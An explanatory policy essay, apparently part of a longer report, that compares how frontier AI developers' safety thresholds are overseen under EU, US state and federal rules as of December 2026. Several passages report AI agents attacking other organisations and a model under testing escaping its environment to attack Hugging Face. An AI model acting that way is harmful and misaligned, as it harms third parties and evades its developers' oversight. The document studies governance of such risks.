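SecureBio had only four working days with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI could decide how long to give it. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need the developer's permission, but of the authorities compared here, only the European Commission has a clear legal right to test a model over the company's objections and then order it off the market. American state laws mostly require developers to publish safety rules and follow them. Congress has passed no AI safety law, yet in June 2026 the federal government restricted the best models of two American companies.

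The table compares the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rules and status | Who sets the danger threshold | Who may inspect | Must an outsider evaluate? | What the public sees | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Developer, under the code | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes under the code, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | The Commission, which can restrict or recall a model |
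| California's SB 53, in force | Developer | Nobody has a general right to test | No | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody, though the state can sue over broken rules or false statements |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer | Nobody has a general right to test | No | Safety framework | Nobody, though the state can seek penalties |
| Executive Order 14409, signed June 2026 | Director of the National Security Agency | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No | Nothing | Nobody, under the order itself |
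| White House Accord, voluntary | Developer | An auditor the developer hires | Yes | Nothing | The developer's own board |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in committee | Developer | Auditors, licensed verifiers | Yes, for large developers | Framework, model reports and redacted audits | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can start by demanding documents and warning that it may fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model. The AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts for the evaluation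 and to demand access to the model, including its source code.

The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

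The AI Act sets a threshold based on computing power. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer of such a model has extra duties, including testing it and reporting serious incidents. Nobody can tell from that number whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. Each signatory of the code of practice sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities by defining risk tiers.

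The Commission therefore has no official list of dangerous abilities to check a model against, but it can still reach a different conclusion from the developer's. Suppose a company reports that its model is below its cybersecurity threshold, but the Commission's experts find that the model can break into hospital networks. The Commission could restrict the model because of the danger, without deciding whether it met the company's definition of "Critical" or "High".

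### When Europe calls for outside evaluators

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory agrees to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model, in addition to running its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one it has already assessed.
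- It can also go ahead without one if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating their work after every minor update. But the company makes the comparison, so if it decides that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, that decision can go without an outside check. The exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one also matters, because there are few evaluators and several developers may want the same ones at once.

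Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described the duty more strongly. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said in Lisbon in November that the AI Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but the specific call for outside experts comes from the code. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that good internal tests are enough. Virkkunen's remark suggests that the Commission would resist that argument.

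### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, external evaluations and how the companies monitor models already on the market. A separate set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

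By September, the Commission was talking about stronger measures. After news that OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

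On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Companies must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said both had done so. But she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still had no overall picture, partly because the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. The office was still analysing the answers to its August questions.

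It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI was still testing. Some specialists therefore think the Act doesn't apply, but a Commission official has argued that it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

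The answer also matters for thresholds, because METR relied partly on the scores of unreleased models to measure Anthropic's progress. If the exemption is broad, the Commission might not be able to test a model until it goes on sale.

### Auditing the rules or testing the model

California's SB 53 is the model for much of the American legislation. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. In the report, the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it may answer that it used none. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

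A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore face a penalty, but someone has to find the breach first. Checking whether a company followed its rules is also different from checking whether its conclusion was right. Suppose a framework says that a model crosses the biology threshold if it scores above 80% on any of ten tests. A compliance auditor confirms that the company ran all ten, that the highest score was 74%, and that the right committee signed the result, so she reports that the company complied. An evaluator who retests the model with better prompts might get 85%, which would put it over the threshold. A microbiologist might say that the threshold is too high, because a model that scores 60% on these tests is already dangerous. SB 53 does not require a compliance audit, a retest by an evaluator, or an expert review of the threshold.

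SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is the closest it comes to letting the state dispute a finding. A court hearing such a case might have to examine the evidence behind a developer's claim that its model was safe. But the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption would probably protect a claim like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which matched the company's best guess.

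New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The stronger version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the risk regardless of the company's own threshold. The state dropped this provision when it amended the law.

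Illinois lawmakers passed their own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, cover the verifiers themselves. In the versions legislators debated in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Such a body could refuse to certify a model, which would give the developer a reason to listen, but it couldn't stop a release.

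The White House has opposed some of this state legislation. In February it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required published safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June, two members of Congress circulated a draft federal law that would have restricted state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the three-year restriction.

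### The NSA's threshold

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It is the only set of rules in the table under which a government official decides what level of ability counts as dangerous. The order requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had 60 days to set this up.

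Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is over that level. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order says that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's finding could, in theory, ignore it.

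The test also covers only one of the dangers developers track. A model could be excellent at designing pathogens or speeding up AI research without becoming a covered frontier model.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the first time the administration has directly engaged with testing frontier models before release. The law firm thinks the new institutions matter more than the voluntary label suggests. That seems right, because a company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill for chip exports and data centres, may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA.

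The order does not mention CAISI, which already tests models for the government. The agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists CAISI's voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under such agreements, CAISI can tell a developer that its model is more dangerous than the developer thinks, but it can't make the developer act on the warning. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

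### The restrictions of June 2026

The government soon showed it could stop a release anyway. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes the result as an involuntary licensing system in practice. Its author may not be a neutral observer of a restriction on OpenAI's model, since he is a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy and he attached a disclaimer that the article doesn't give OpenAI's views. But his description fits what happened better than the order does. The order expressly created no power to license models, so the government can't have got that power from it.

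His main objection is that nobody, including the officials granting permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. The dates support him, since the restrictions came in June and the agencies had until 1 August to develop the classified test. A company that wanted to comply could not have looked up the standard, which may not have existed. He expected officials to refuse every request for a full release until they had a standard they were comfortable with.

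Such delays are expensive because developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model's revenue came in evenly over six months, a three-week suspension would cost the developer about 12% of it. He also argues that a developer can improve its safeguards only by seeing how large numbers of people use the model, which it can't do while the model is off the market. That argument is stronger for safeguards that refuse too many harmless questions than for a model that might cause a disaster in its first week.

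### Should a government test be secret?

There is a good case for classifying the test itself. Its tasks may copy weaknesses in real military or power networks, and publishing them would help attackers. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data, as it does for ARC Prize and Epoch. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers and American defences that no AI company does, so a test based on that knowledge could be far more realistic than a set of puzzles.

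The government can disclose which capabilities would make a model fail while keeping the test itself secret. A developer could know that its model will be restricted if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, without knowing which network the NSA will use. ARC Prize already works this way, with public rules and hidden tasks.

The government could reply that a published pass mark would encourage developers to aim just below it, or would show foreign governments which attacks US officials worry about. Both risks are real, but officials could reduce them by giving the full standard only to cleared employees at each developer. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials could do this without a new law, but it doesn't require them to.

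Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as it did with FrontierMath, though Epoch at least published its corrections. If a classified test contains a bug that makes every model look dangerous, companies and outside experts without access to the test can't find it. The order doesn't provide for a second team of cleared specialists, from outside the NSA, who could check the test and hear appeals.

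### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the Accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. A company could therefore receive a damning audit report, show it only to a few directors and still claim to have honoured the Accord.

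Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such promises can still have legal effects, because they shape what people consider reasonable conduct. If a model causes harm and the victims sue, their lawyers may ask why the developer didn't have the outside audit that its competitors had accepted as normal. They could even make this argument against companies that never signed.

The administration has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit. If the auditor helps write the standards during that month, it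 will later be checking its own work.

The Accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. That law would be weak in one respect, because the audited company's directors would make the final decision about a bad audit.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would go much further than SB 53. Developers would still set their own thresholds, but the bill separates two of the checks that SB 53 leaves out.

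Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor could see unredacted material and interview staff, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only the company's staff use. It could find the framework too weak even if the developer had fully complied with it.

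The standard for adequacy is vague. The developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Two honest verifiers could weigh a small chance of disaster against a large expected gain in medical research and reach opposite conclusions. A developer would still choose its own verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, so the credit-rating problem could easily recur.

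The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, though the bill doesn't require the verifier to rerun a developer's tests. The department would also receive unredacted copies of the framework and model reports that a developer publishes with redactions. If Anthropic's August statement had appeared in such a report, officials could have read the private estimate as well as the public wording.

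The Secretary of Commerce could overrule a developer by suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, so a suspension could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

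The developer could ask for a hearing, in which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. But the Secretary could act without the agreement of the department's own AI security chief, much as OpenAI's chief executive can act without the agreement of the company's safety group. The bill would require a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary had published methods for making one, so the Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

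The emergency power would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions like those imposed in June would need written reasons, a time limit and a way to challenge them in court. Developers may find this the most attractive part of the bill.

Anthropic has been promoting a different bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. That would protect developers better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it would be slower in an emergency. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in how hard it is for the government to stop its models.

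Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte.

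Her changes could be important. The July text would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while the new version would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would also require disclosures and audits for AI that helps to build better AI. The July text defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, crimes committed by a model and loss of control, so a doubling in the speed of research would not by itself have been grounds for an emergency order.

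### Has any authority contradicted a developer?

METR has publicly disputed a threshold finding, but it has no legal power. None of the official actions described here is a ruling that a developer was wrong about its own threshold. By mid-October, the Commission had asked questions but had not found a breach of the AI Act or imposed a penalty. Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents too.

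The June restrictions come closest to a government overruling a developer's threshold assessment. The government overruled Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to release their models, which is far more drastic than disagreeing with a system card. But it acted out of security concerns and published no finding that either company had misjudged a threshold. Either company could say that its assessment was correct and that the government wanted less risk.

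That is partly because almost all of the rules leave the threshold to the developer. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore has little reason to argue about whether it meets the company's definition of "Critical". It is simpler to ask the company to hold the model back, or to find a breach of some other duty. The NSA's threshold is the exception, but if the agency disagreed with a developer about a model's hacking ability, the public might never hear of it.

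Regulators may also use a developer's own findings against it. In October, Virkkunen said that the industry's warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. OpenAI had nearly done this when it released Astra with a Critical label. If regulators ban products because developers declare them dangerous, developers will have even more reason not to declare it. An authority that relies on developers' honesty therefore also needs to be able to test the models that developers call safe.
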